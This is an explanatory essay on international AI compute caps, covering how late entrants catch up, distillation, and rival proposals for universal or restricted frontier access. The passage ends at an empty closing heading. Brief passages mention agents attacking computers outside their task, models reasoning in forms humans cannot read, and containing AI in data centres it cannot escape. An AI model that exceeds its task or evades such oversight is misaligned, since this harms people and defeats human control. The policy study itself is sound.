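# Catch-up and the spread of frontier AI under a compute cap

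## What a compute cap limits and what it leaves open

A compute cap is an agreed limit on how much computation a developer may use to train any single artificial intelligence (AI) model. Researchers and campaign groups have proposed such caps as the core of an international agreement, mainly to stop anyone from building systems that humans could not control or that would help people make weapons of mass destruction. Because models trained with more computation tend to be more capable, limiting the size of training runs also roughly limits what the strongest models can do. A cap alone does not settle how many states and companies may build models up to that limit. If the leading developers stop at the limit while those behind them keep going, the two groups converge on roughly the same level. Supporters of caps disagree about whether that would make an agreement fairer and more durable or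 would put dangerous models into more hands.

### Training compute and the ceiling

Training a model means repeatedly adjusting the numbers inside it (its parameters) until it fits its data. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes. The usual unit is the FLOP (floating-point operation), a single calculation such as an addition or multiplication. A run of 10^25 FLOP involves ten trillion trillion of them. FLOP measures the amount of computation, while FLOP per second (FLOP/s) measures the speed of a chip or data centre, and some proposals limit both.

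The ceiling is the most training compute that a cap permits. A ceiling-level model is one trained with that much compute, and a frontier developer is any firm, state body or consortium able to train one. A late entrant is a state or firm that is below the ceiling when the cap takes effect and later reaches it or tries to. Catch-up is the narrowing of the gap between late entrants and the developers that led at the start.

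Treaty designers favor limits on compute because compute is easier to measure than danger. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, reviewed the proposals made since 2023 and found that most of them regulate by training compute. Chips are physical objects from a concentrated supply chain, so inspectors can count them and suppliers can withhold them. The alternatives are harder to use because there is no objective measure of training data quality, and a model's capabilities are difficult to predict before it exists. But the link between compute and capability is only an empirical pattern, and researchers disagree about whether to count just the initial training or also the later refinement of a model (post-training) and the computation it uses when it answers.

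A cap would prohibit developers from exceeding a compute threshold, whereas rules so far have only placed requirements on those who do. The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models above 10^25 FLOP, and a Biden executive order required reports on models above 10^26 FLOP.

### Vertical and horizontal spread

Nuclear policy analysts distinguish vertical spread from horizontal spread. Vertical spread occurs when actors that already have a capability acquire more of it, as when a nuclear state enlarges its arsenal. Horizontal spread occurs when more actors acquire the capability. A compute cap restrains vertical spread because no developer may train above the ceiling, but it does not restrain horizontal spread unless the parties add a further rule.

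Some proposals also limit the number of developers who can train the largest models. Scholefield and colleagues describe a plan by Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil under which a single multinational consortium would develop all models above 10^24 FLOP. A licence quota, meaning a fixed number of permits to train near the ceiling, would allow more than one developer. Ordinary licensing does not limit the number, since every applicant who meets the safety conditions can get a licence.

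### The ceilings that researchers have proposed

Proposed limits vary widely. The earlier proposals reviewed by Scholefield and colleagues would begin regulation at levels between 10^21 and 10^25 FLOP. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight more recent proposals, four of which would prohibit training above a set level of compute. These four are *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* by Aaron Scher and colleagues, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* by Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues, and *Keep the Future Human* by Anthony Aguirre, all in versions from 2025.

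| Proposal | Ceiling on a training run (FLOP) | Level at which oversight begins (FLOP) | Strict limit on processing speed (FLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 | 10^22 (monitoring) | None specified |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 | None specified | None specified |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 | 10^25 (licensing) | 10^19 |
| Aguirre | 10^27 | 10^25 (licensing) | 10^20 |

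The highest ceiling is a thousand times the lowest. Scher and colleagues would also prohibit post-training above 10^23 FLOP, so that a developer could not use a second large run to improve an existing model.

The speed limits can greatly affect how long a training run takes. A cluster running continuously at 10^19 FLOP/s would need 10^8 seconds, a little over three years, to complete 10^27 FLOP. At 10^20 FLOP/s, the same run would take under four months. If the speed limit applies to the training cluster, late entrants could arrive years apart under two agreements with the same ceiling on training compute but different speed limits.

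### What it takes to reach each ceiling

The number of chips a run needs gives a sense of who could train up to each of these levels. Nvidia's H100 has a peak speed of about 10^15 FLOP/s. If a chip with that peak speed delivers 40% of it in practice, since chips in a large run spend much of their time waiting for data, it performs 4 × 10^14 operations per second. A run of 10^25 FLOP then needs 10^25 ÷ (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^10 chip-seconds, or about 6.9 million chip-hours. To finish the run in 100 days, or 2,400 hours, the developer needs about 2,900 chips.

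EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) gives a rental price of $2.95 per hour for an H100 at the end of November 2026. The other rows of the table follow by multiplication.

| Ceiling (FLOP) | Chip-hours | Chips for a 100-day run | Rental cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 690,000 | 290 | $2 million |
| 10^25 | 6.9 million | 2,900 | $20 million |
| 10^27 | 690 million | 290,000 | $2 billion |

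These figures are rough. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that in mid-October completed rentals averaged $2.74 an hour, while the median advertised rate was $3.53. At those rates, a 10^25 run would cost between $19 million and $25 million. Prices are also rising. Observer's *Even Nvidia’s Rivals Are Buying Jensen Huang’s Rubin Chips* (2026) reports that customers renewing multiyear rentals of Nvidia's Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H100, agreed to pay up to twice their original rate. The table also covers only one successful run. It excludes salaries, data, failed attempts and the many smaller experiments that come before a large run, and a customer who wanted 290,000 chips at once would be unlikely to get them at the going hourly rate.

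Even so, the three ceilings differ greatly in who could reach them. At 10^24 FLOP, the hardware would fit into about three shipping containers, based on Koopmanschap and Barten's figure of 100 chips per 12-metre container, and many universities and medium-sized companies could pay the bill. At 10^25, a well-funded start-up could take part. 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that publishes research and interviews on global problems, describes four Chinese engineers who flew to Malaysia in 2025 with suitcases of hard drives to train a model on about 300 rented servers. Such servers usually hold eight chips each, so the engineers had roughly 2,400 chips, not far short of the number in the example. At 10^27, a developer would need about 1.4% of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips that Koopmanschap and Barten report worldwide. Only very large companies and a few governments could manage that now.

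A low cap holds every developer to weaker models, but it also lets far more developers reach the cap. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that enforcement gets harder as the compute needed for a violation shrinks, because more actors can commit one and small facilities are harder to find than large ones.

### Where the states stand now

A cap agreed today would start from a very uneven distribution of computing power. The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal*, an opinion piece by Nicolas Miailhe of the diplomacy forum AI Safety Connect, gives the United States roughly 75% of global AI computing capacity, China 15% and the European Union about 5%. Miailhe names no source for these figures, but the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, also uses an American advantage of about five to one. Other counts show a wider gap. Koopmanschap and Barten report 1.12 million chips attributed to China,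 under 6% of the world total, and 80,000 Hours puts the American advantage at 16 to one.

People disagree partly because they are counting different things. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, takes the figure of 16 from work by the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, and uses it to compare the leading American labs with the Chinese labs, including the compute that Chinese labs rent abroad. Comparing labs is the better way to judge who can train the best model, because a country's chips also run search engines, recommendation systems and chatbots, and no single developer can use them all.

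A small national share is still enough for a large run. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) argues that export controls affect a country's AI industry as a whole more than any individual training run. If the 1.12 million chips attributed to China were all as fast as the chip in the worked example, they could do more than 380 runs of 10^25 FLOP at once, or three runs of 10^27. Many are slower and most are busy with other work, but this hardly matters at the lower ceilings because the margin is so large. A shortage of chips would not keep China from reaching a ceiling of 10^25, though it might well delay a second or third Chinese developer at 10^27.

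China's supply of compute also depends partly on American decisions. According to IFP figures in Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard*, remote access to foreign data centres accounts for nearly a quarter of Chinese AI compute, and smuggled chips for a further fifth. On 19 November 2026 the US Commerce Department extended its controls to certain overseas data centres that rent advanced computing power to Chinese companies. Lin reports in *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models* that the Chinese developer Zhipu may have to postpone its next flagship model into 2027. Lin also reports that if Moonshot, another Chinese lab, lost all access to computing power abroad, the time between its major releases could grow from about six months to more than a year.

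China trails the United States by less in AI capability than in chips. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, combines the results of many tests into a single index. On that index, every frontier model since 2023 has come from the United States, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. Epoch dates models by their public release. ChinaTalk would add about two months to the American lead, because Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their strongest models in-house for a while, whereas Chinese labs tend to publish quickly. The new restrictions may widen the gap. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* put the likely lag at up to nine months, compared with an earlier estimate of three to six.

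A lag of seven months can mean two things. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 distinguishes the backward-looking gap (how long ago the leader was where the follower is now) from the forward-looking gap (how long the follower will need to reach the leader's present level). Epoch's seven months is a backward-looking figure. Estimating how soon late entrants would reach a ceiling requires the forward-looking gap, which is a forecast that depends on where the followers' progress has come from.

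### How followers gain from leaders

A good part of followers' progress comes from the leaders. The most discussed channel is distillation, in which a developer trains its own model to imitate a stronger model's answers to many questions. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* explains why this takes far less computing than doing the original work. Developers at the frontier have nobody better to copy, so they rely on reinforcement learning, in which a model repeatedly attempts a set goal and learns from its successes. American firms now spend more than half of their computing resources on such methods. A follower can skip most of the trial and error. In one experiment, a small model from the Chinese lab DeepSeek rose from 14.6% to 45.8% on a mathematics test after training on 800,000 examples written by the company's most powerful model. Anthropic reported in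 September 2026 that five Chinese firms had collected more than 180 million messages from its models in five months.

ChinaTalk prefers the broader word "drafting", after the way a cyclist rides in another's slipstream. A lab that trails by a few months can buy training environments and specialised datasets for a fraction of what the first customers paid, and can adopt efficiency gains that others have already proven. It can also read what the leaders publish, hear what their staff let slip, or steal from them. Epoch AI adds that just knowing something is possible prompts other labs to work on it. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release, despite limited public information. Several other labs released reasoning models soon after OpenAI released its first, o1.

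ChinaTalk estimated in December 2026 that Chinese labs were six to seven months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind without distillation. This builds on an estimate by IFP, which used the historical relation between compute and capability. IFP estimates that a sixteenfold advantage in compute should produce a lead of about 13 months, and that distillation recovers about half of that. If each doubling of compute adds the same amount of time to the lead, the four doublings in a sixteenfold advantage add 3.25 months each. The 6.5 months recovered through distillation then equal two doublings, or four times the compute, which agrees with the statement by 80,000 Hours that distillation is like giving Chinese companies four times as many chips.

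The estimate depends heavily on whether the ratio between labs is the right one to use. If the true advantage were five to one, compute alone would predict a lead of about seven and a half months, which is close to what Epoch observes, and drafting would explain almost none of it. ChinaTalk describes the evidence on distillation as scarce, and Moonshot denies that the gains in its Kimi K3 model came from it. It is well supported that followers learn a good deal from leaders, but the figure of six or seven months is much less certain.

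### What happens when the leaders stop

If a cap takes effect when the leading developers are already at the ceiling, late entrants can still enlarge their training runs until they reach it too, and they can still copy the methods that the leaders have published or revealed. A follower that kept up its former pace would arrive about seven months later.

Catching up would probably take longer under a cap. Followers formerly moved fast partly because they had a steady supply of new and better models to learn from. Under a cap, fewer such models would appear, and followers would take the easiest lessons from the existing ones first. Imitation also has a limit. As followers get closer to the leaders, they have less left to copy and must discover more for themselves, with as much effort as the leaders needed, so catch-up continues but slows. Zhang Yiming, the founder of ByteDance, reportedly forbade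 his AI division to distil other companies' models. According to a Chinese outlet's paraphrase, quoted in AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*, he told staff that copying Claude would at best let them keep closing the gap and that they would find it difficult to truly surpass the original.

The leaders may also keep improving their models, because a cap on the size of training runs does not stop a lab from finding methods that produce a stronger model with the same compute, unless the agreement also restricts research. Under a low cap, labs would compete mostly in this way. According to 80,000 Hours, American companies were already spending tens of millions of dollars to train a model before DeepSeek's breakthrough in January 2025, which is about what a run of 10^25 FLOP costs in the worked example. If the cap were set at that level, late entrants could soon match the size of the leaders'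 runs, and any remaining gap would come from data, methods and experience.

Other factors speed up or slow down catch-up but don't reverse it. Algorithmic progress reduces the compute needed for a given capability, so many proposals include regular revisions of the cap. Hardware prices determine how many firms can afford a training run. Skilled researchers also take their knowledge with them when they move between labs and countries.

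Late entrants would therefore tend to approach a fixed ceiling, within months or over several years depending on its height and on their access to chips and to the leaders' work. This raises two questions for anyone designing an agreement: whether convergence increases the number of actors who hold dangerous models or are one step from building prohibited ones, and whether a frontier shared by many independent developers is safer than one kept by a few. A person might accept that convergence puts dangerous models in more hands and still prefer it, either because a small group with a permanent lead is the greater threat or because the states outside that group would otherwise never sign the agreement.

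## The case for one ceiling that everyone may reach

A universal rule sets one ceiling for every developer and does not limit how many may train up to it. Its supporters can argue that the height of the ceiling matters more than the number of developers who reach it. If models at the ceiling are safe, it matters little how many developers have one. If they are unsafe, the leaders should not have them either, and the right response is to lower the ceiling for everyone, not just to keep newcomers from reaching it.

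The dilemma is most persuasive to people who mainly fear that humans will lose control of AI. An AI system that pursues goals its makers never intended is dangerous whoever built it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) argues that nobody yet knows how to align a superintelligence (an AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks) with human values, and that anyone who built one would therefore threaten everyone. If this is right, restricting the work to a few careful labs would offer little protection.

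The idea dates back at least to 2023, when Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil wrote a draft treaty that combined a global compute cap with a clause on sharing the benefits of AI. Their cap exempted a single multinational consortium, which could train larger models. Two more recent plans would apply one ceiling to everyone but set it at very different levels. Scher and colleagues would cap new training below the compute used for several well-known 2025 models, whereas the AI Futures Project would let models improve until they outperform the best human experts.

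### A low ceiling on compute

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, published their draft agreement in November 2025. Under the agreement, developers would need approval for runs between the monitoring level of 10^22 FLOP and the ceiling of 10^24, and inspectors would check that these runs used only permitted methods. Smaller runs would not need approval.

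Anyone with more computing power than 16 H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it in a monitored facility. At the chip speed assumed in the earlier example, 16 of these chips would take 18 days to complete a run of 10^22 FLOP and about five years to complete one of 10^24. The owner of a small unmonitored cluster could therefore carry out a run large enough to require approval, but could not realistically reach the ceiling.

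Late entrants would gain the same right to train as the leaders but not equally good models, because people could go on using existing models, including those above the ceiling. Scher and colleagues estimate that two of these, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, took about 4 × 10^24 and 5 × 10^24 FLOP to train. Late entrants could at least run both, because the developers have published the models' parameters (open weights). They could not run the leaders' best unpublished models, and the agreement would forbid them to train equivalents at that scale.

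The right to change the rules would also be unequal. An Executive Council, initially just the United States and China, would govern the agreement and could later admit other powerful states. Scher and colleagues want to keep the Council small so that it can adjust the rules quickly. They expect most other countries to join the agreement once those countries understand the risks, and would also offer them security and access to AI infrastructure. For states that still refuse, they propose economic sanctions and, as a last resort, disrupting the offending projects.

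Their plan includes every state for a practical reason, whatever the merits of universality as a principle of fairness. Followers that had not signed would reach the leaders' level and keep going. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would draw level in about six months. If the United States and China both halted without global enforcement, the next closest actor would likely catch up in a couple of years, although they add that nobody knows how long it would then take to get from the current frontier to superintelligence.

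Scher and colleagues admit that their agreement would give up the American lead in AI and some beneficial capabilities, impose costs on industry and financial markets, and risk exposing secrets to foreign inspectors. They accept this because they think the race is worse, and argue that even a 10% chance of human extinction would justify a halt. The halt could last for decades. They would consider ending it once researchers had spent years successfully solving alignment problems and agreed on methods that would work for superintelligence, and once governments had strong controls against misuse.

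### A higher ceiling with open research

AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* presents "Plan A", a detailed scenario offered as a recommendation, not a forecast. In it, the American and Chinese governments act together to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), which reported the launch on 9 July 2026, the plan would do this through slower research, more openness from AI labs and a wider distribution of power among companies and countries.

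Plan A's ceiling is a level of capability, not an amount of compute. After a halt of about six months in 2029, companies resume training under supervision. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), an unofficial account by a contributor to the project, describes a moving ceiling that both countries raise at the same rate. The two governments stop raising it in the mid-2030s at what Daniel Kokotajlo, whose team wrote the plan, calls "top-expert-dominating AI". In an interview with him, Rodriguez and Cox (2026) say these systems are like humans but cheaper and faster, with a population that doubles once or twice a year. Only 8% of Americans in the scenario still have jobs by 2036–37. If researchers have not solved alignment by 2040, the pause can continue indefinitely.

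Catch-up is a goal of Plan A. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez and Cox that other companies and countries should be able to reach the frontier, and that slower progress and open research would make this happen without a separate policy. The plan calls this openness total research transparency. The *AI 2040 transparency plan*, a supplement to the scenario, would require companies to make nearly all their algorithms, code and experiments public. Anyone could buy computing time inside the research data centres and work there with the same access as a frontier company's own staff. Model weights and much of the training data would stay secret, under guard.

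A newcomer could then build a frontier model by buying enough compute and using the published methods. Data and some know-how would still be hard to copy, and the supplement very roughly estimates that 67% of algorithmic progress would leak. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by a co-author of the plan, predicts that AI will become an ordinary mature industry like car manufacturing or telecommunications, with many suppliers in many countries.

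The main argument for a single ceiling that everyone may reach is political. As AI systems take over more of the economy, whoever controls the best ones will control much else, and a handful of companies in one country could become a global oligarchy. The *AI 2040 transparency plan* argues that this is much less likely if many companies in many countries have similarly powerful AI. Customers could then switch suppliers, and people whose government used AI for propaganda might get accurate information from a foreign system.

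Openness should also weaken the incentive to abandon safe methods. Current models do much of their reasoning in readable text, which lets humans check it for signs of trouble. A company might get better results by letting its model reason in a form that humans cannot read, and today it has reason to try this before a competitor does. If competitors could immediately copy the method, the company would gain little by going first. But *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* acknowledges that a company would gain equally little from paying for safety research that its competitors could use for free, and proposes large public subsidies to make up for this.

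Each country would regulate its own companies, with no global regulator supervising them. Governments could see one another's rules and the activity in one another's data centres, so they could negotiate until their rules matched. The agreement would begin with the United States and China and, according to Rodriguez and Cox, eventually include every country that controls a major AI programme or part of the chip supply chain. Astral Codex Ten gives these later members a weaker role, close to that of non-voting observers, and the contributor calls their inclusion "a nice gesture" that is not strictly necessary. They would follow the rules in return for data centres on their territory, access to the models and a share of the wealth.

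The two plans therefore rely on the dilemma in different ways. The MIRI agreement is meant to keep the models themselves too weak to cause a catastrophe, whereas Plan A allows models that clearly could cause one. Astral Codex Ten explains that Plan A's safety case rests mainly on keeping the AI systems inside data centres they cannot escape, with other AI systems and humans watching them. The *AI 2040 transparency plan* adds that stolen weights would help secret projects and increase the risk of misuse, and that protecting them will probably be necessary once models match top human experts. Many companies could train a ceiling-level model, but none could take it out of the guarded facilities. Plan A can accept more developers only as long as the guards and inspectors can handle all of them.

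### How safe the ceiling has to be

The safety of a ceiling is a matter of degree, though the dilemma treats a ceiling as either safe or unsafe. Suppose each developer with a ceiling-level model independently has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing a disaster in a given year. The annual risk is 0.1% with one developer and 1 − 0.999^50, or about 4.9%, with 50. A government might tolerate the smaller risk and refuse the larger, so the number of developers would matter a great deal. If the chance per developer were one in a million, 50 developers would together create a risk of only 0.005%, and their number would hardly matter.

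Supporters of a universal rule can reply that governments should lower the ceiling until the risk per developer is that small. This is a fair answer, but it means giving up useful models that a few developers might have handled safely. It also requires knowing how dangerous a given amount of compute is. Scher and colleagues concede that nobody knows what scale of training would produce particularly dangerous capabilities, so they propose setting the ceiling low from the start to leave a wide margin.

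Better algorithms would shrink that margin. Scher and colleagues cite research finding that the compute needed to reach a given capability has fallen by a factor of three each year. The table applies this rate to their ceiling. The second column gives the compute a developer would need today to match a future run of 10^24 FLOP. The third gives the ceiling that would hold capability at today's level, and the last shows how long a single H100 would need for a run of that size.

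| Years after the cap | Today's equivalent of a 10^24 run (FLOP) | Ceiling needed to hold capability constant (FLOP) | Time for that run on one H100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^24 | 10^24 | 79 years |
| 2 | 9 × 10^24 | 1.1 × 10^23 | 9 years |
| 4 | 8 × 10^25 | 1.2 × 10^22 | 1 year |
| 6 | 7 × 10^26 | 1.4 × 10^21 | 40 days |
| 10 | 6 × 10^28 | 1.7 × 10^19 | 12 hours |

At this rate, a developer at the ceiling could match DeepSeek-R1 after about 15 months. After a little over six years, a run of 10^24 FLOP, the lowest ceiling in the earlier comparison, would achieve what a run of 10^27 FLOP, the highest, achieves today. The rule on unmonitored clusters would fail sooner, because after four years the owner of 16 H100s could, in about three weeks, train a model as capable as today's ceiling allows.

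Progress would probably be slower than this under a real cap. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* presents evidence that many improvements give their full benefit only when developers also use more compute. In one set of experiments, replacing the LSTM, an older language model design, with the transformer, which current models use, was equivalent to a sixfold increase in compute in runs of about 10^15 FLOP and a 28-fold increase at about 10^17. Researchers measured the threefold annual gain while training runs were growing fast. Some of it would disappear if runs stopped growing, so the table is best read as a pessimistic case.

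Progress can also come in sudden jumps that an average rate doesn't show. Scher and colleagues report an estimate that the transformer alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, or nearly two years of progress at once. A comparable discovery under a cap could make a safe ceiling unsafe with little warning. They also worry about methods unlike today's deep learning, which might need far less compute.

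Developers can also improve a finished model by letting it compute for longer when it answers, which is known as inference scaling. The *Inference Scaling and AI Governance Technical Report* warns that this could undermine rules based on training compute. MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* finds that it does not completely break the thresholds. The post also considers having a model use a lot of compute to produce high-quality training data for a better successor, which then does the same. A limit on the compute for each training run would not cover the compute used to produce the data unless inspectors counted it too.

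### Moving the ceiling and restricting research

The simplest reply is that governments can adjust the ceiling. Scher and colleagues would allow changes both during negotiations and after the agreement takes effect. But the table shows how far the ceiling might have to fall. As it fell, inspectors would have to monitor ever smaller clusters, and eventually ordinary consumer computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor consumer computers and think it would be wrong to try.

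Lowering the ceiling would also affect late entrants more than leaders. A lower limit holds capability constant only for developers who have the latest algorithms. If the leaders had kept their best methods secret, newcomers would have less compute and worse methods, and the gap could widen again. Plan A avoids much of this problem by publishing the methods.

Scher and colleagues therefore also want to restrict research. States would ban work that advances general AI or makes the agreement harder to verify, while allowing narrow applications such as self-driving cars. They think this is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, and they point to existing limits on nuclear and chemical weapons research. They dislike restricting research, but see no other way to stop capabilities from growing under a cap.

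The AI Futures Project would slow research by regulating what companies do in large data centres, but would still publish the results. The plan's co-author prefers that progress come from more compute rather than better algorithms, because guards can watch chips, while ideas spread. In the online discussion of the project's announcement, one reader objected that researchers might still find and publish a method efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware. He wanted security clearances for researchers and criminal penalties for spreading such knowledge. A member of the project replied that secrecy would make it harder for the public to judge the risks. Another participant pointed out that if only the American and Chinese governments knew of such a method, each could use it without the other knowing.

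Research bans would slow the discovery of dangerous methods, but a government would struggle to prove that no small team was working on one. Publication makes cheating by known developers easier to notice, but it also gives every discovery to developers no one knows about. Members of the AI Futures Project do not claim to have settled the matter, and one of them conceded in the same discussion that a ban on large-scale AI research might be better than Plan A.

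Both groups agree that a cap on compute would not be enough by itself. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* estimates that carrying out the plan well over ten years would give a 95% chance of a great future, compared with 50% for a uniform slowdown enforced only through harsh compute caps and 20% for no slowdown. It rates the uniform slowdown lower because that would hold back safety research along with everything else. These are a co-author's guesses about his own plan. Kokotajlo is gloomier and told Rodriguez and Cox that even Plan A would carry roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe. The plan's authors put the chance that governments adopt anything like it at 5–20%.

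A movable ceiling also needs someone to decide when to move it. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that Plan A explains in detail how governments would monitor computing and destroy each other's data centres if the agreement failed, but gives no procedure for agreeing on what to permit. The MIRI agreement assigns the decision to a body, but that body starts with only two members, rivals who may interpret the same evidence differently. If they could not agree that a new method had made the ceiling unsafe, the ceiling would stay where it was while every developer beneath it trained stronger models.

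## The case for keeping the frontier to a few leaders

Two governments might fail to agree on when to lower a compute cap, and 20 would find it even harder. Some researchers and AI executives therefore want to limit who reaches the frontier as well as how fast or how far the leaders may go. The leaders would accept limits on their own work and keep others from getting the chips, models and methods they would need to catch up. Most of these writers are discussing a general slowdown rather than a fixed cap on compute. Their arguments are still relevant to a cap, though a cap changes some of them.

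### Why fewer developers might be safer

A small group can reach decisions more easily. If lowering the ceiling required every party's consent, and each party independently had a 90% chance of agreeing, two parties would both agree 81% of the time, ten parties 35% and 20 parties 12%. Real governments influence one another, so these figures only illustrate the problem. A small group is also easier to watch. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, expected that regulators could concentrate on the five to ten largest companies, because no one else could afford the biggest training runs.

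Fewer developers also means fewer places from which a model can leak, since each developer has its own staff and computers to guard. Anyone who steals a model's weights can copy them endlessly, and nobody can recall the copies. Belfield cites a RAND scale with five levels of security for AI labs. In 2024 no company had reached the third level, at which a lab could probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees but not the best state hackers. Reaching the highest levels may take help from intelligence agencies, which could more easily help five companies than 50.

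Finally, a developer with nobody close behind can stop to test a model, or spend months on safety research, without losing its place.

### Whom each proposal would keep out

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, relies most on this last argument. At Davos in January 2026, he said AI companies could not slow down because geopolitical adversaries were building the same technology at a similar pace (Observer, *Dario Amodei Challenges Jensen Huang’s Vision of Global A.I. Integration*, 2026). By September he wanted them to slow down anyway, because AI had begun to speed up its own development and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computers unrelated to their task (Amodei, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, 2026). He thinks even "an extra year or two" before models reach critical capabilities would greatly reduce the danger, if researchers used the time well.

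Amodei proposes that outside evaluators work inside each frontier company, that companies in democratic countries agree to limit the pace of progress, and that their governments seek agreements with authoritarian states. He ties the size of any slowdown to the American lead, warning that if democracies slow down by more than their lead, projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party will pull ahead (quoted by Zilan Qian of the research organisation GovAI). He therefore wants the lead to be as large as possible.

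Under this plan, companies in democratic countries could stay at the frontier. Chinese developers would lose access to advanced chips, the machines that make them and data centres abroad, and American companies would do more to prevent distillation and the theft of weights. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) reports that Amodei expects these measures to widen the American lead over the next three to five years.

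Amodei proposes agreements with China on shared dangers but would not give it chips in return. The agreements could start with a ban on certain uses of AI and extend to joint limits on how fast AI improves itself. Any agreement would have to be verifiable or narrow enough that a breach would not give one side a decisive military advantage. His follow-up essay of November 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, again proposes both talks with China and "holding the line on export controls".

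Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge, would exclude states based on their conduct, regardless of their alliances. He modelled his Secure Chips Agreement on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which forbids its members to export nuclear material to states that do not accept international safeguards. Members of the agreement would not sell large quantities of the most advanced AI chips to any state that failed to meet the safety standards of a new International AI Agency. A state that met the standards could buy the chips and train frontier models, and a state that had lost access could regain it by complying.

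The agreement would need only a few members to work, because the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea control the supply of advanced chips. Belfield compares this with the nuclear trade, where each controlled item has between six and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making AI chips have only one to three manufacturers. The agreement would cover fewer than one in 400,000 chips, so ordinary computing would continue as before.

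Enforcement would develop in stages. Six large companies would first report sales to a registry, and auditors would then check at random that the chips were where the registry listed them. Later chips might confirm their own location by replying to a coded message from an inspector, who would time the reply. It would arrive slightly late if someone had moved the chip to another continent. Members would start refusing to sell to states outside the system only in the last stage.

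*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, proposes a strategy of deterrence, competitiveness and nonproliferation. Nonproliferation is meant to stop terrorists and other rogue actors from using AI systems with the skills of an expert hacker or virologist. Governments would track advanced chips and license their sale, companies would guard their model weights, and developers would build in safeguards against dangerous requests.

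China could stay at the frontier under the strategy that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose. They don't offer it chips in exchange for cooperation, but they think rival powers share an interest in keeping frontier systems from terrorists. Deterrence is supposed to restrain the powers themselves. No state could expect a bid for AI dominance to succeed, because others could sabotage its projects.

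Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang disagree with Anthropic about what would be destabilising, although both favour export controls. In its paper on the state of AI in 2028, Anthropic hopes for a commanding democratic lead and calls a neck-and-neck contest destabilising. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that a lead that looked likely to become decisive would itself be destabilising, because it would give rivals a reason to attack.

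### Three aims that call for different policies

People who want to limit the spread of frontier AI often combine three aims: keeping non-state actors from getting models that could help them make weapons, keeping rival states behind, and keeping the number of negotiating parties small. A policy that serves one of these aims can work against another.

To keep dangerous models from terrorists, governments must make sure that everyone who has one guards it. A Chinese lab that protects its weights is less of a problem for this purpose than an American lab that publishes them. This requirement has to apply at home as well as abroad, and it works best if rivals cooperate. 80,000 Hours points out that most Chinese developers currently publish their best models. Slowing those developers down gives everyone else a few more months to prepare for each model but does not stop its release.

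Keeping a rival country behind requires export controls, protection against distillation and strong security against spies. The measure of success is the gap between the leading country and the rival. The leading country can have two frontier developers or 20, as long as their work does not reach the rival.

Negotiations stay small only if few independent developers or governments have a say. The most capable rival has to be one of them, because otherwise the agreement would not bind the state most able to break it. Belfield proposes a joint project in which the United States and its allies would bring their largest training runs into a few secure facilities. This would limit the number of parties more directly than his chip agreement, for which any number of states could qualify.

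The table shows how four policies would affect each aim.

| Policy | Keeping models from non-state actors | Keeping rivals behind | Keeping negotiations small |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban open weights for ceiling-level models | Strong help if all developers comply | Some help, since rivals have less to copy | No direct effect |
| Stop selling advanced chips to China | A delay of some months | Strong help while China depends on imports | Some help if fewer developers reach the ceiling, but China still has to take part |
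| Sell chips to China in return for inspections | Help if inspectors also check security | Harm, since China gets more compute | Help in reaching a deal with the main rival |
| Merge allied developers into one project | Help, with fewer copies to guard | Depends on how fast the project moves | Strong help |

Chip sales to China show the conflict most clearly. Amodei would refuse to sell because he wants the United States to keep its lead. Someone mainly worried about terrorists might accept a sale if Chinese labs admitted inspectors and stopped publishing weights in return. Belfield would allow sales to any state that met the standards, although he expected the first version of his agency to consist of American allies, without China.

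Governments can pursue more than one aim at once, but they need to decide what they would give up for each. IFP, the Washington think tank, recommends both measures to strengthen American leadership in AI and joint US–China work on ways to verify an agreement. These are compatible unless China asks for chips in return for verification.

### Whether a lead of months is long enough

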